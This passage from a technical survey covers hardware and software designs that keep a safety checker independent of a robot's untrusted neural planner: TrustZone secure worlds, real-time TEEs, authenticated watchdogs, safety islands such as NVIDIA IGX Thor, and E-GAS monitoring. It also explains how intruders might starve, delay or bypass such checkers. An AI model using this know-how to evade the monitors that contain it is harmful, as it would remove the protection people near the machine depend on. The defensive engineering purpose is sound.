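When the controller ran in the normal world, the ball swung more and more as the team increased the delay towards 12.5 milliseconds, and longer delays soon made the system unstable. The team then put the measured delays into a model of the beam, where a 5-millisecond delay worsened the measure of control quality by about 43 per cent. When the controller ran in the secure world, the attacker tried to occupy the processor permanently in one test and called secure functions continuously in another. The continuous calls raised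 the delay before the controller started from 1.25 to about 2.2 microseconds. The calculated control quality stayed within 0.03 per cent of the undisturbed case.

This is good evidence that an intruder in the normal world cannot starve a secure controller, but the ball-and-beam controller is only a few small matrices. Putting a neural planner in the secure world would bring in large, unverifiable software. The Lund approach suits the simpler programs between the planner and the wheels, such as the fallback controller and the loop that holds the wheels at the approved speed. Signed messages would not replace the checker either, because a compromised planner with a valid key could sign a dangerous speed.

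The two papers therefore disagree less than they appear to. Longari and colleagues want to keep a large, frequently updated controller out of the trusted computing base, while Gunnarsson and colleagues protect a small one that rarely changes. A robot with a neural planner usually has both kinds of controller.

### Asking a remote device to approve each action

*TRUST.IO* (Spensky, Machiry and colleagues, 2020) deals with machines that act on commands from elsewhere, such as a door lock controlled by a phone. It lets software on the machine use a protected pin only if the phone confirms that it sent the command.

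When the firmware in the normal world writes to the pin's register, the hardware blocks the write and raises an exception, which starts TRUST.IO in the secure world. TRUST.IO decodes the interrupted instruction to find out what the firmware tried to write. It then encrypts the address, the value, a nonce and a counter with a key that it shares with the phone. The firmware forwards this challenge over its existing network connection but cannot read it, or alter it without being detected. The phone confirms only if the details match an order it has just sent. TRUST.IO then performs the write itself, or silently drops it if the confirmation is missing.

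Because the hardware catches the access, the designer doesn't have to find every place in the firmware that uses the pin. The warehouse checker could use the same method with a planner that writes to the motor directly, as long as the processor reports the blocked write in a form the secure world can handle.

The confirmation adds a delay. On a 333-megahertz Xilinx board, switching a light took 204 milliseconds with TRUST.IO and 0.6 without it, and almost all of the difference came from communicating with the remote device. At full speed, the warehouse robot would travel 41 centimetres in that time. A faster board running Linux took about 5.6 milliseconds, but the researchers did not know the manufacturer's proprietary settings for securing the pin, so an intruder with root access could have written to it directly. Spensky and colleagues say that TRUST.IO may not suit anti-lock brakes, and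 that it does not support actions that a machine repeats indefinitely on its own. They also do not claim that their prototype's encryption protocol is secure.

Even a fast version of the phone's confirmation would not replace the checker, because it proves only who ordered an action, and the action may still be unsafe. It also doesn't fit commands that the AI component produces itself, because no remote device ordered them. In the warehouse, it would be more useful for rare decisions by people, such as raising the speed limit or restarting a robot after an emergency stop.

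### What to do with a rejected command

Hasan and Mohan's prototype blocks rejected commands, and they mention alarms and substitute commands as alternatives. Blocking a command does not stop the warehouse robot, because its motor timer keeps the wheels turning at the last approved speed. The checker therefore has to send a safe command in place of any wheel command it rejects.

Clamping interferes least with the planner. The checker replaces a rejected command with the nearest acceptable value. If the robot is moving at 1 metre per second, a person is 1 metre ahead and the planner commands 2 metres per second, the checker can pass 1.81 metres per second instead. This speed satisfies the stopping-distance rule, so the robot can still brake in time if the next check requires it. If the robot's present speed already breaks the rule, the checker must brake the robot.

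Clamping can also change the robot's direction. The robot steers by turning its wheels at different speeds. Suppose the planner commands 2 metres per second on the left and 1.6 on the right, and the limit is 1.5. If the checker limits each wheel separately, both turn at 1.5 and the robot drives straight. The checker should scale both speeds by the same factor, to 1.5 and 1.2, so the robot follows the same curve more slowly.

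Clamping the planner's commands still lets it choose the direction, so a fallback controller is safer if the planner has crashed or an intruder controls it. In Hasan's rover, the verifier sent the motors the command that its rules prescribed for the rover's position. This was possible because the correct command for following a line is obvious in each position, unlike when planning a route through a warehouse. For CyFence, Longari and colleagues recommend a pairing much like Simplex, with a second controller that no attacker can reach. In their simulation, the second controller was identical to the original as it was before the attack. Such a copy helps against tampering, but it would repeat any mistake in the original design.

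Longari and colleagues suggest a shutdown for machines such as collaborative robots, where the best response changes from moment to moment. A shutdown needs little code, but the designer has to know what the machine does without power. A robot arm may drop its load unless it has brakes that engage when the power fails. Freezing in place is also the wrong response if the arm has trapped someone's hand.

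For some machines, stopping is itself dangerous. A drone that cuts its motors falls, a car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a collision, and a patient may need the drug that a pump has stopped delivering. Hasan and Mohan point out that a drone takes time to fall if false commands turn off its propellers, so a checker can still prevent a crash by blocking those commands within that short time. Something must then fly the drone. For this reason, the HACMS helicopter's geo-fence checker commanded the helicopter to circle.

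A fallback controller that keeps a machine moving needs more sensors and more code than one that applies the brakes. A drone's fallback must at least measure the aircraft's orientation and correct it many times a second. A car's fallback may have to find the hard shoulder and check that it is empty. This can require a neural network, which brings back the original problem of software that nobody can fully verify. A slower stop within the lane may be less safe in principle but easier to get right.

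The designer also has to decide when the planner gets control back. Returning control automatically after each stop suits a brief mistake, but an intruder could use it to repeat the same dangerous command. The intruder could also provoke rejections to keep the robot still, and the checker cannot prevent that without accepting unsafe commands. After several rejections in a short time, the checker can hold the robot in its safe state until a person releases it. The release signal has to come from a source that Linux cannot imitate, such as a button wired to a secure pin.

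## Making sure the checker runs on time

Most TEEs protect a program's secrets and integrity but not its availability, which for a safety checker means getting processor time before every deadline. Their designers mainly wanted to protect keys and payments. A hostile Linux cannot steal a key by not calling OP-TEE, but it can keep the warehouse checker from running.

A secure timer lets the checker run without waiting for Linux to call it. An intruder can still delay the checker by slowing the processor's clock or keeping a shared bus busy. The protection itself also takes time.

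### What a world switch costs

Hasan and Mohan's SCATE switches into the secure world separately for each motor command it checks. On a Raspberry Pi 3 with Linux and OP-TEE, the switching took about 66 milliseconds per check. Their rover's controller runs five times a second and issues four commands each time, two for wheel speeds and two for directions. Checking all four took 261 milliseconds, but the controller has to finish within 200. On a software model of a Cortex-M33 running FreeRTOS, a small real-time operating system, they measured 2 milliseconds.

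Other measurements are far lower. *Preserving Physical Safety Under Cyber Attacks* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives an upper limit of 12 microseconds for the hypervisor LTZVisor. CyFence, running on a real Cortex-M33, took 27 microseconds for the check and both switches together. The figures differ so much partly because they cover different things.

| Time | Hardware and software | What the time covers |
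|---|---|---|
| 66 ms | Raspberry Pi 3, Linux and OP-TEE | The route from a Linux program to the secure world, through both operating systems |
| 2 ms | Simulated Cortex-M33, FreeRTOS | A switch between the worlds, as timed in the simulation |
| Under 12 µs | Cortex-A9 at 667 MHz, LTZVisor | A switch between two virtual machines, one in each world |
| 27 µs | Cortex-M33 on a Nucleo board, CyFence | Both switches and the check itself |

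Hasan and Mohan attribute the long delay on the Raspberry Pi to calls through the Linux kernel and OP-TEE. *MiniTEE*, a lightweight TEE for real-time systems, separately times the stages of such a call, including setting up a context, passing through the secure monitor, and starting or resuming the secure task. A program that sets up its connection once and keeps it open may therefore need much less than 66 milliseconds per check. The 2-millisecond figure is weak evidence because Arm's software models are built to run code correctly, not to reproduce its exact timing.

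Suppose a controller runs every 20 milliseconds and its ordinary calculations take 10. If each check takes *c* milliseconds, the number of checks *n* must satisfy

10 + *nc* ≤ 20

The remaining time is enough for exactly five checks at 2 milliseconds each or 370 at CyFence's 27 microseconds, but a 66-millisecond check doesn't fit.

The number of calls matters as much as how long each one takes. Four separate calls took nearly all of the rover's 261 milliseconds. If the controller had submitted all four commands in one call, it would have needed roughly 63 milliseconds, well within its limit. The warehouse robot likewise needs only one check per period for all its wheels.

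The engineer has to plan for the longest time a check can take, not the average. If the warehouse checker can take up to 1 millisecond, its timer must fire at least 1 millisecond before the end of the period, whether or not the planner has finished.

### Checking commands at random

Hasan and Mohan check a random selection of commands in each period. They treat the choice as a game between the designer and an attacker who knows the designer's strategy. The designer weights each command by importance, and an optimisation program calculates how often to check each combination of commands. A separate calculation finds how many checks each task can include without making any task late.

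If the rover checks two of its four commands in each period, with every pair equally likely, each command has a one-in-two chance of being checked. An attacker who forges the same command every period therefore has a (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, chance of escaping the check five times in a row.

Hasan and Mohan tested the method on the rover, a quadcopter's flight controller, a robotic arm and a syringe pump. All four missed their deadlines when the checker examined every command, but met them when it examined no more than half. Checking selectively used 30 to 47 per cent less processor time than checking every command, but 1.5 to 3.2 times as much as checking none.

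In 1,000 attacks on each machine, random checking detected the forgery on average one to three periods later than full checking. The slowest 1 per cent of detections took at least 3 extra periods on the rover and 12 on the arm. The arm has to handle a new object every 250 milliseconds, so 12 periods last 3 seconds. With two of the arm's four commands checked, and all four equally likely to be picked, fewer than 1 per cent of attacks would go undetected for more than six extra periods. The selection was therefore probably uneven, although the researchers gave all commands equal weight.

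The larger problem is that one bad command may be enough to cause harm, and the 1/32 only describes how soon the system notices an attack. The first forged command gets through half the time, and on a syringe pump that command may deliver an overdose. The quadcopter's slowest detections took at least eight extra periods, or 1.6 seconds, and a freely falling object drops 12.5 metres in that time.

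Random checking suits machines that an attacker can harm only slowly, such as a heating system. It does not suit the warehouse robot, because the robot travels another 4 centimetres with each missed check at full speed, and no safety margin covers every possible run of missed checks. A design with fewer or faster calls can check every command instead of a random sample.

### Reserving processor time and devices

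RT-TEE, a modified version of OP-TEE, makes the TEE responsible for availability as well (Wang, Li and colleagues, *RT-TEE*, 2022). For RT-TEE to work, the chip must let the secure world control access to every device, provide a secure timer that can take the processor away from Linux, and have a clock that no software can alter (Wang, Li and colleagues, *Demo*).

RT-TEE schedules programs in two layers. The top layer divides processor time between the two worlds, and a second scheduler in each world decides which of that world's programs runs next. Only the top layer and the secure world's scheduler belong to the TCB. Linux keeps its complicated scheduler, which can divide only the time the top layer allocates to it.

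Engineers must still calculate whether the secure world's share of processor time is enough. Suppose the top layer reserves 2 milliseconds for the warehouse checker in every 20-millisecond period but doesn't fix when in the period the checker runs. The checker might run at the start of one period and the end of the next, leaving a gap of 36 milliseconds. The robot could travel 7.2 centimetres in that time. The designer must either allow for that distance in the stopping-distance rule or run the checker at a fixed time in each period.

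Besides processor time, the checker needs access to the scanner and the motors. If the planner is in the middle of a long camera transfer on a bus that the scanner shares, the checker has to wait for a less important program, a problem known as priority inversion. RT-TEE therefore filters requests to devices. One filter checks the address and content of each request, and another limits how long an untrusted program can occupy a device.

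Moving complete device drivers into the secure world would make the TCB much larger. Real-time programs tend to repeat the same few requests, so RT-TEE records the messages that a driver sends to a device and later replays them from a much smaller program. The recorded messages are specific to one device, so a robot maker would have to repeat the recording for each sensor and motor driver. The public version of RT-TEE runs on the QEMU emulator, but its one example of a recorded driver, for a barometer, works only on the hardware used in the original study. *Real-time Availability in Safety-Critical Cyber-physical Systems* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2024) adds full-featured drivers that run in a sandbox inside the TEE and serve the untrusted programs.

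The researchers tested RT-TEE with a simulated rover, a simulated plane, and a quadcopter in both simulation and real flight. In a later demonstration, an attacker who controlled Linux halved the processor's clock frequency while a simulated drone was estimating its position. At half the frequency, a 12-millisecond calculation takes 24 milliseconds and no longer fits into a 20-millisecond period. With ordinary OP-TEE, the drone strayed more than 3 metres off course, far enough to hit machinery in the factory hall where the test data came from. RT-TEE blocked frequency changes while critical tasks were running, and the error stayed small.

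The demonstration covers a single attack, but it shows why the robot's designer must secure the clock settings as well as the timer. RT-TEE also runs on the Raspberry Pi 3, whose hardware cannot protect peripherals from Linux, so a test on that board can show that the scheduling works but not that an intruder cannot bypass the device filters.

Van Eyck's *Keeping safety-critical programs alive when Linux isn't able to* describes a similar project that puts a real-time scheduler inside OP-TEE. The project aims to let safety programs meet their deadlines even if the Linux kernel crashes or an attacker gains administrator rights.

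### When the secure world makes other programs late

Giving the secure world priority can cause problems in the normal world. A real-time operating system there usually keeps time by counting ticks, which are timer interrupts at a fixed interval. Some secure services block the normal world's interrupts, including these ticks, while they run. An attestation service, for example, may do this so that malware can't interrupt the measurement and move to memory the service has already checked.

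Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing*, show that this makes the operating system's clock fall behind. The interrupt controller can store only one waiting tick, so any others that fall due during the secure call are lost. Their number is

lost ticks = max(0, ⌊(*φ* + *A*)/*T*⌋ − 1)

Here *A* is the length of the secure call, *T* is the tick interval, *φ* is the time between the last tick and the start of the call, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. If ticks come every millisecond and a 3.8-millisecond call starts 0.4 milliseconds after a tick, four ticks fall due during the call and three are lost. By this formula, a single call shorter than the tick interval loses no ticks. But when Joia Neto and colleagues added frequent, short security checks to ordinary programs, the clock fell steadily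 further behind in every program they tested.

The clock loses far more time during a single call to a longer service. On a Cortex-M33 with a tick every 0.1 milliseconds, measuring 256 kilobytes of flash memory put the FreeRTOS clock 238 milliseconds behind. Zephyr, another real-time operating system, lost 202 milliseconds. Installing a 128-kilobyte patch put each system's clock about 2.9 seconds behind.

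In the researchers' solution, the secure world measures how long it blocked the interrupts and corrects the operating system's records before handing back control. A tick can also wake a waiting task or end a time limit, so the correction reproduces these effects as well as updating the tick count. It requires no changes to the operating system. In tests with a motor, the lost ticks disturbed the control of its speed and position, and the correction solved the problem. They report no significant slowdown.

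Correcting the clock doesn't make up for the time when the normal world couldn't run. In 2.9 seconds, the warehouse robot could travel 5.8 metres without a new command from its planner. The checker can still run during a long secure service if the secure timer has a higher priority than that service. If the service blocks the secure timer too, the robot should be stopped with its brakes on before the service starts.

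### A trigger that malware cannot switch off

A checker that relies on a timer is safe only while nobody can disable the timer. TrustZone can protect the timer's settings, but the cheapest microcontrollers don't have it. For these chips, *GAROTA* (Aliaj, De Oliveira Nunes and Tsudik, 2021) presents a small circuit that makes sure a chosen event always starts a chosen program. The event can be a timer running out, a signal on an input pin or a message from the network.

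The circuit sits beside the processor and observes which instruction is running, which addresses the processor and the DMA controller use, and whether interrupts are on. It resets the chip if

- anything other than the protected program writes to program memory or to the settings of the interrupt;
- software outside the protected program switches interrupts off;
- the processor enters the protected program anywhere except at its first instruction, or leaves it anywhere except at its last;
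- an interrupt or a DMA transfer occurs while the protected program is running.

After a reset, the protected program runs before any other application, with interrupts and DMA off. Malware that causes repeated resets therefore cannot stop the program from running, although it can still keep everything else on the chip from making progress.

In one of the team's examples, a temperature sensor raises the voltage on an input pin when the temperature passes a limit. The voltage change starts a program that sounds a buzzer, even if malware controls all other software. In another example, a timer starts a safety task at regular intervals, which is what the warehouse checker needs.

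The researchers added the circuit to an open-source version of the MSP430, a 16-bit microcontroller, and ran it on an FPGA. The circuit added 42 logic blocks (2.3 per cent) and 33 registers (4.8 per cent), and by default it reserves 2 kilobytes of program memory. It didn't slow software down. The researchers also proved that the circuit follows its rules. The proof assumes the processor works as specified, and it doesn't cover the protected program, which could still contain a wrong braking rate.

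A robot maker cannot add this circuit to an existing chip, because the chip manufacturer has to build it in. *ACFA* (2023) extends the approach with an interrupt that only its own hardware controls and software cannot block. This interrupt lets a device report how its software has been running and repair itself after an attack.

### Watchdogs that require a signed ticket

An ordinary watchdog timer restarts the device after a software crash, but an intruder who has taken over the software that resets the timer can keep resetting it. An authenticated watchdog restarts the device unless it regularly receives a signed message, called a ticket, from a trusted server.

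Cider, an early system of this type, used a separate microcontroller as the watchdog. *The Lazarus Effect* (Huber, Hristozov and colleagues, 2020) points out that for a small device, such a watchdog is as complex as the device it protects. Cider also relied on a type of memory chip that small devices usually lack. Lazarus, the system presented in the paper, instead runs the watchdog as software in TrustZone's secure world.

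To postpone a restart, the normal software requests a nonce from the secure world and sends it to the server. Unless there is reason to distrust the device, the server signs a ticket containing the nonce. The secure world checks the signature and the nonce, then extends the deadline. If the server doesn't sign a ticket, the device restarts into a small recovery program, which downloads approved software and replaces anything an intruder left behind.

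Most hardware watchdogs can count only a few minutes, while a ticket may need to last for hours or weeks. Lazarus therefore uses a counter. With a one-minute watchdog and a ten-minute ticket, the secure world resets the watchdog ten times before letting it run out.

Lazarus needs TrustZone or a similar TEE, a source of random numbers, an ordinary watchdog and a reset that returns the chip to a clean state. Huber and colleagues built it on an NXP microcontroller with a 96-megahertz Cortex-M33 and 320 kilobytes of memory. The secure part has just under 5,000 lines of code, not counting cryptography and hardware libraries. They report that Lazarus has a negligible effect on speed while the device is running.

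Lazarus also blocks the chip's deepest sleep modes, which can stop the clock that drives the watchdog. Without this block, malware could put the device to sleep and avoid the restart indefinitely. Lazarus limits how often normal software can write to flash memory, because malware could otherwise wear out the memory and make the device impossible to repair.

An authenticated watchdog is far too slow to replace a safety checker. In the warehouse robot, the checker would keep an intruder from hurting anyone, and the watchdog would eventually remove the intruder. The designer must also allow for a failed network connection, which stops the tickets just as a refusal does. A robot that engages its brakes before restarting can cope with this, but a drone would need a ticket that lasts for the whole flight.

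### Restarting before an attacker can do harm

Abdi and colleagues also use restarts, but schedule them so close together that an attacker never has time to cause damage. Their method relies on the machine's inertia, because of which even an attacker with full control of the motors needs some time to bring the machine from a safe state to an unrecoverable one.

After each restart, the controller loads clean software from read-only memory and keeps its network connections closed. The fallback controller holds the machine steady while another program calculates the safety window *λ*. This window must be short enough that the machine stays within its safety limits whatever the motors do, and that the fallback controller can still recover it at the end. The program then sets a separate timer to trigger the next restart. The timer accepts one setting after each restart and ignores any others until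 it runs out. The controller waits until the timer is set before it opens its connections and starts the normal software, which an attacker may take over.

If a restart takes *T*ₛ, it must begin no later than *λ* − *T*ₛ after the calculation, because the attacker's last command may still be driving the motors while the computer restarts. For the warehouse robot, the worst case at full speed is that it continues straight towards the person. It needs 1 metre to brake from 2 metres per second, so with a person *d* metres away

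*λ* = (*d* − 1)/2

At 3 metres, the window is 1 second. On the researchers' board, a restart took up to 0.39 seconds, so the next restart would have to begin within 0.61 seconds. At 1.5 metres, the window is 0.25 seconds, which is shorter than the 0.39-second restart. The fallback controller would then have to slow the robot before the planner could take over again.

Abdi and colleagues also built a version with TrustZone and LTZVisor that runs the same calculation in the secure world. In this version, a secure timer interrupts the normal software instead of restarting the computer. They compared the two versions on a bench-mounted model helicopter with two motors and on a simulated warehouse heating system.

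| | Model helicopter | Simulated heating system |
|---|---|---|
| Longest safety window | 1.23 s | 6,235 s |
| Time available to the normal controller, with restarts | 51.2% | 99.9% |
| Time available to the normal controller, with TrustZone | 85.1% | 99.9% |

With restarts, the helicopter's normal controller was unavailable almost half the time. With TrustZone, it was unavailable about 15 per cent of the time, mostly while the system calculated the safety window. TrustZone also let the normal controller operate in a range of states more than three times as large, including states where the safety window was shorter than the time a restart takes. The heating system gained nothing from TrustZone because its temperature changes so slowly.

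The restart version needs only read-only storage and an external timer, for which the team used a low-cost microcontroller. Each restart also removes malware from the running system, although an attacker can use the same flaw to get back in. With TrustZone alone, an intruder can stay in the normal world indefinitely and keep the machine from doing useful work. The researchers therefore added a 1 in 1,000 chance of a restart each time the secure program ran, and allowed it only when the machine was in a state where it could restart safely.

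An earlier design, *ReSecure* (Abdi Taghi Abad, Hasan and Caccamo, 2016), keeps the machine under control even during a restart. It puts the safety checker and the fallback controller on separate hardware and restarts only the computer that runs the complex controller. A crash, a suspected intrusion or a periodic timer can trigger the restart. The timer matters because an intruder may evade or disable the intrusion detector.

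### Sharing memory with a busy accelerator

Even a checker that starts on time may finish late if it shares memory with a neural network. Processors keep recently used data in a cache, a small memory that is much faster than the main one. A large network reads many megabytes of weights, which push other programs' data out of the shared cache. TrustZone's mark on each cache line stops Linux from reading the checker's data but not from displacing it. The checker then has to fetch its data from main memory, where a graphics processor or neural accelerator may already have many requests waiting.

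Suppose, using invented figures, that the checker reads 2,000 cache lines one after another. This takes 20 microseconds from the cache at 10 nanoseconds per line, 200 microseconds from idle main memory at 100 nanoseconds, and 1 millisecond from busy memory at 500 nanoseconds, 50 times as long as from the cache. The warehouse robot could still meet its 20-millisecond deadline, but Nesti and colleagues' pendulum checker, which runs every 2 milliseconds, would spend half its time on these reads. They measured less than 4 microseconds for each of the checker's steps, but the neural network beside it had only 769 parameters, far too few to fill a cache.

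An engineer can reserve part of the cache for the checker. In many caches, an address determines which group of lines can hold its data. A hypervisor can therefore give the checker and Linux pages of memory that map to different groups, a method called cache colouring. For example, a 2-megabyte cache with 16 lines in each group and 4-kilobyte pages has 32 colours. Reserving four colours for the checker would give it 256 kilobytes of cache where no program in Linux could displace its data. Some chips can divide the cache in hardware instead.

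Main memory needs a separate limit, because the checker and the accelerator still share the connection to it. A regulator can limit the accelerator's memory time in each short period by making it wait once it reaches the limit. Suppose the accelerator may use 600 microseconds of every millisecond, and the checker needs 200 microseconds of memory time. If the memory always serves the accelerator first, the checker waits longest when the accelerator uses its full 600 microseconds at the end of one period and again at the start of the next. The checker then waits 1,200 microseconds and finishes after 1,400. Without the regulator, the accelerator could keep it waiting indefinitely.

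The bound holds only if the regulator covers every device that can compete for the memory. A regulator that counts only requests from the processor cores would miss those from the graphics processor. Arm's optional MPAM extension lets a chip label memory requests and set limits for each label, but the chip maker has to build it into the cores, the cache and the memory controller. Linux must also be unable to change the settings, so it makes sense for a hypervisor such as CLARE, which already divides the memory, to control them.

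These limits slow the neural network because they leave it less cache and less time to access memory. Contention is easier to avoid on the smaller warehouse robot, where the checker has its own memory block. The network's weights and intermediate results are stored elsewhere, so the accelerator should rarely compete with the checker for memory.

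## Putting the checker on a separate processor

Limits on cache and memory use make a shared chip more predictable, but the planner and the checker still depend on the same hardware. With TrustZone, they may run alternately on one core, using the same arithmetic circuits, caches, clock and power supply. TrustZone cannot detect a fault in any of these parts.

### One fault in both worlds

Suppose a transistor fails in the core's multiplier, so that the output bit worth 4 is always 0. At full speed the checker squares 2 and should get 4, which is 100 in binary, but the multiplier returns 0. The stopping-distance rule then counts only the 0.2 metres that the robot covers before the brakes grip. The checker approves full speed with a person 0.2 metres away, although the robot needs 1.2 metres to stop. The secure world's memory is intact and the checker still runs on time, so it keeps resetting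 the watchdog.

The planner and the checker use the same multiplier, so one fault can both cause a bad command and disable the check on it. A failing voltage regulator can also make the core miscalculate in both worlds, and a clock failure stops both.

Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure. If each of two processors has a probability *p* of failing on a given day, and a fraction *β* of those failures affects both, then

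P(both fail) ≈ *βp* + *p*²

If *p* is, for illustration, 1 in 10,000 and there are no common causes, both fail on the same day once in 100 million days. If only 2 per cent of failures are shared, this happens once in about 500,000 days, which is about 200 times as often. When two worlds run on one core, *β* is close to 1 for faults in that core. A hypervisor can give the checker its own core, but the cores still share the clock, the power supply and usually some of the cache.

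### A safety island

A safety island is a processor reserved for safety functions, with its own resources, on the same chip as the main processor. The warehouse checker would run there all the time, without world switches, and Linux could not occupy the checker's core. The planner would write its commands to a small shared memory, and only the island would be connected to the motors.

Chip makers usually build islands from cores that can detect their own faults. Hopkins (2017), in *Secure a safe future with Arm systems*, names Arm's Cortex-R52 as a processor for this purpose. The most common way to detect faults is lockstep, in which two identical cores run the same instructions and a circuit compares their results. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) calls it the dominant mechanism for the strictest automotive safety level. In the multiplier example, one core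 returns 0 and the other returns 4, so the circuit raises an alarm.

If two cores disagree, the robot has to stop because comparing their results doesn't reveal which is right. With three cores, a majority vote can identify the faulty one. The research chip Carfield, described in *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (2026), has an island with three 32-bit cores in lockstep, two 64-bit cores for ordinary software, and a separate security domain for secure boot and cryptography. Safety and security therefore have separate processors on the same chip.

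A safety island's isolation depends on what it shares with the rest of the chip and who can control it. *Automotive HSMs* (2026) examines a related design, security islands that hold a vehicle's cryptographic keys. These have their own clock and reset domains but may share memory blocks or cryptographic accelerators with the rest of the chip to save silicon. Sharing makes the design harder to verify and raises the risk of an attack across the boundary if someone misconfigures the isolation. The same applies to a safety island. If Linux can reset the island, stop its clock or replace its program, an intruder in Linux can disable the checker without breaking through the isolation.

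### NVIDIA IGX Thor

IGX Thor, NVIDIA's computer for industrial robots, combines a safety island with an external microcontroller and an optional hypervisor. In June 2026 NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics, a safety system built around IGX Thor. The AI software runs on 14 Arm cores and a large graphics processor. The safety island is a redundant set of processors with its own memory, power rail and clocks, according to NVIDIA's safety brief, and its own inputs and outputs, according to the company's launch article.

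The chip can test its own logic and memory for hidden faults. A software package collects hardware errors from across the chip and passes them to the island and the external microcontroller. Regular heartbeat messages show whether each level is still running.

The external microcontroller is on the carrier board, the circuit board that the computer module plugs into. NVIDIA's datasheet lists the island as part of the T5000 module, but the microcontroller only as part of the T7000 board kit. A robot maker that designs its own carrier board for the module therefore has to add a microcontroller. NVIDIA's *Safety MCU* explains that on the previous model, IGX Orin, the microcontroller is always on and controls the main chip's power and recovery pins. For Thor, the brief states only that the microcontroller monitors faults and triggers safety responses.

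Customers can choose between two software arrangements, both in early access at launch. In one, Linux runs alone on the main cores. In the other, a hypervisor divides those cores between a virtual machine running Linux for AI and one running QNX, a real-time operating system, for safety-critical functions. In both, the island and the microcontroller run their own small real-time systems.

The warehouse planner would run in Linux and the checker on the island. Safety software too large for the island, such as a program that extracts people's positions from several scanners, could run under QNX. In NVIDIA's trailer-loading example, a small program on the island similarly determines when a forklift's onboard safety system may be muted.

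NVIDIA claims a lower safety level for the main chip than for the island. Its claims use the safety integrity levels of the general standard IEC 61508 (SIL 1 to SIL 4) and the automotive levels of ISO 26262 (ASIL A to ASIL D). NVIDIA states that its development process complies with ISO 26262 up to ASIL D. For random hardware failures, it claims only ASIL B and compatibility with SIL 2 for the Thor chip, and compatibility with SIL 3 for the island.

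The difference affects where to put the checker. Hopkins explains that at ASIL D, the hardware should detect or control at least 99 per cent of the faults that could by themselves cause a hazard. For ASIL B the figure is 90 per cent, so ten times as many faults may escape. QNX's *Simplifying Safety in Robotics* advertises QNX with IGX Thor as pre-certified up to SIL 3 and ASIL D. But certifying an operating system does not improve the hardware beneath it, and a checker in the QNX virtual machine would still run on the main cores.

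NVIDIA says that two German testing organisations, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland, have confirmed compliance in both its vehicle and robot products. The brief lists a TÜV Rheinland inspection report among the documents for customers but does not describe the report's scope. NVIDIA also runs an accredited laboratory that inspects customers' products. Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is using the laboratory, but an outside agency must issue the final certificate. These are assessments of functional safety, and NVIDIA does not report any test in the brief or the launch article where an intruder on Linux tried to break into the island.

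### A second chip that asks questions

A separate island still shares a chip with the AI component, so overheating or physical damage can affect both. An external safety microcontroller avoids this by having its own package, clock and power supply. It can run the whole checker or test whether the main chip is still fit to run it.

German car makers standardised the second arrangement for the electronic accelerator pedal, where a fault could make the engine race. Texas Instruments (2023) describes their concept, E-GAS, as a well-trusted architecture that designers may use elsewhere if it fits the application. It has three levels:

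- Level 1 performs the function, such as controlling the engine.
- Level 2 checks the function's results, usually on the same processor.
- Level 3 tests that processor from a separate chip.

In the warehouse robot, the planner would be level 1, the checker level 2 and an external microcontroller level 3. Every 20 milliseconds, the microcontroller sends the main processor a question, which is a number that selects a set of test inputs. One set might contain a speed of 2 metres per second and a person 1 metre away. The main processor runs the checker's calculation on these inputs and returns a number computed from the results. The microcontroller compares the reply with a stored answer and checks that it arrived on time.

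With the broken multiplier, the checker would calculate a stopping distance of 0.2 metres instead of 1.2, so its reply would be wrong. One wrong reply might come from a brief disturbance, so the microcontroller could wait for three in a row before opening a relay to cut power to the motors. The robot would need brakes that engage without power. At full speed it would travel 12 centimetres during those three periods, and the stopping-distance rule would have to allow for that.

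An ordinary watchdog would miss a fault that doesn't stop the processor from responding on time. The checker's questions also have to vary, or a processor stuck on one correct answer would keep passing. A patent on USPTO.report describes using a shift register, a simple circuit, to generate random numbers for the question-and-answer exchange.

The relay can also fail with its contacts welded together, and nobody will notice until the microcontroller needs to cut the power. The E-GAS guidelines therefore require a test of the shut-off path in every driving cycle, according to nvdungx's paraphrase in *EGAS Architecture Concept*. A car repair manual on AutoRepairsHQ describes this test, which runs while the engine controller starts up.

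dSPACE sells a version of the concept in the MicroAutoBox III, a computer for testing new control software in prototype vehicles. The questions come from a small logic chip with its own power supply and clock. Engineers can set up as many as 15 question-and-answer tests, each with up to 16 pairs of values. Opening the relay need not stop the vehicle, because engineers can use it to activate a backup controller instead.

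This method is much weaker against an intruder. The questions test whether the processor calculates correctly, and the answers contain no secret. An intruder who controls all the software on the main chip can leave the test routine running while sending dangerous commands. If TrustZone protects both the checker and the test routine, an intruder in Linux cannot interfere with either. The two methods cover different failures, and a robot can use both.

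nvdungx, an automotive engineer, recommends the three-level design for ASIL B and below. Cutting the power suits an engine or a warehouse robot, but not a drone in flight.

In September 2026 NVIDIA introduced Sentry, a data-centre counterpart. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon*, Sentry runs on separate BlueField-4 hardware and can stop an AI agent that tries to cross its software boundary.

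### Hardware between the controller and the machine

The E-GAS microcontroller sits beside the command path and can only cut it. The trustworthy autonomic interface guardian architecture (TAIGA) puts trusted hardware in the path, so the main controller connects to the machine only through that hardware. *Using Heterogeneous Computing to Implement a Trust Isolated Architecture* (2015) describes a version on a Xilinx Zynq-7000 chip.

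All the controller's inputs and outputs pass through the trusted part. It observes the physical process and the instructions from supervisors, not the controller's software, so it doesn't need to recognise specific malware. When it predicts that the machine is about to become unstable, it switches to a trusted backup controller. The researchers used this design to balance a pendulum on a rotating arm and reported greater resilience against simulated attacks that changed the controller's configuration or tampered with network traffic.

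TAIGA provides complete mediation without relying on a secure monitor or a processor's privilege levels. But the trusted circuits share a chip with the untrusted cores, so TAIGA does not remove common-cause failures. A designer who also wanted protection from those could put the same logic on a separate chip.

### A separate board

A safety controller on its own board can also have its own sensors, power supply and network. Fu, Groote and colleagues (2020), in *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving*, divide a self-driving car's protection into three layers. Programs in each virtual machine check for bad sensor data and failed functions. A second layer on each main chip checks for faults in the hardware and the hypervisor. The last layer runs on a separate safety controller, which has access to the chips that manage power and can steer the car over a second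 network using its own sensors.

After a fault, the car can switch to a safety channel, which drives with simpler algorithms and fewer sensors, or to an emergency channel, which stops the car without using any sensors. Fu and colleagues think it would be too expensive for cars to carry three full copies of the driving system, like the three copies of the Boeing 777's flight controls.

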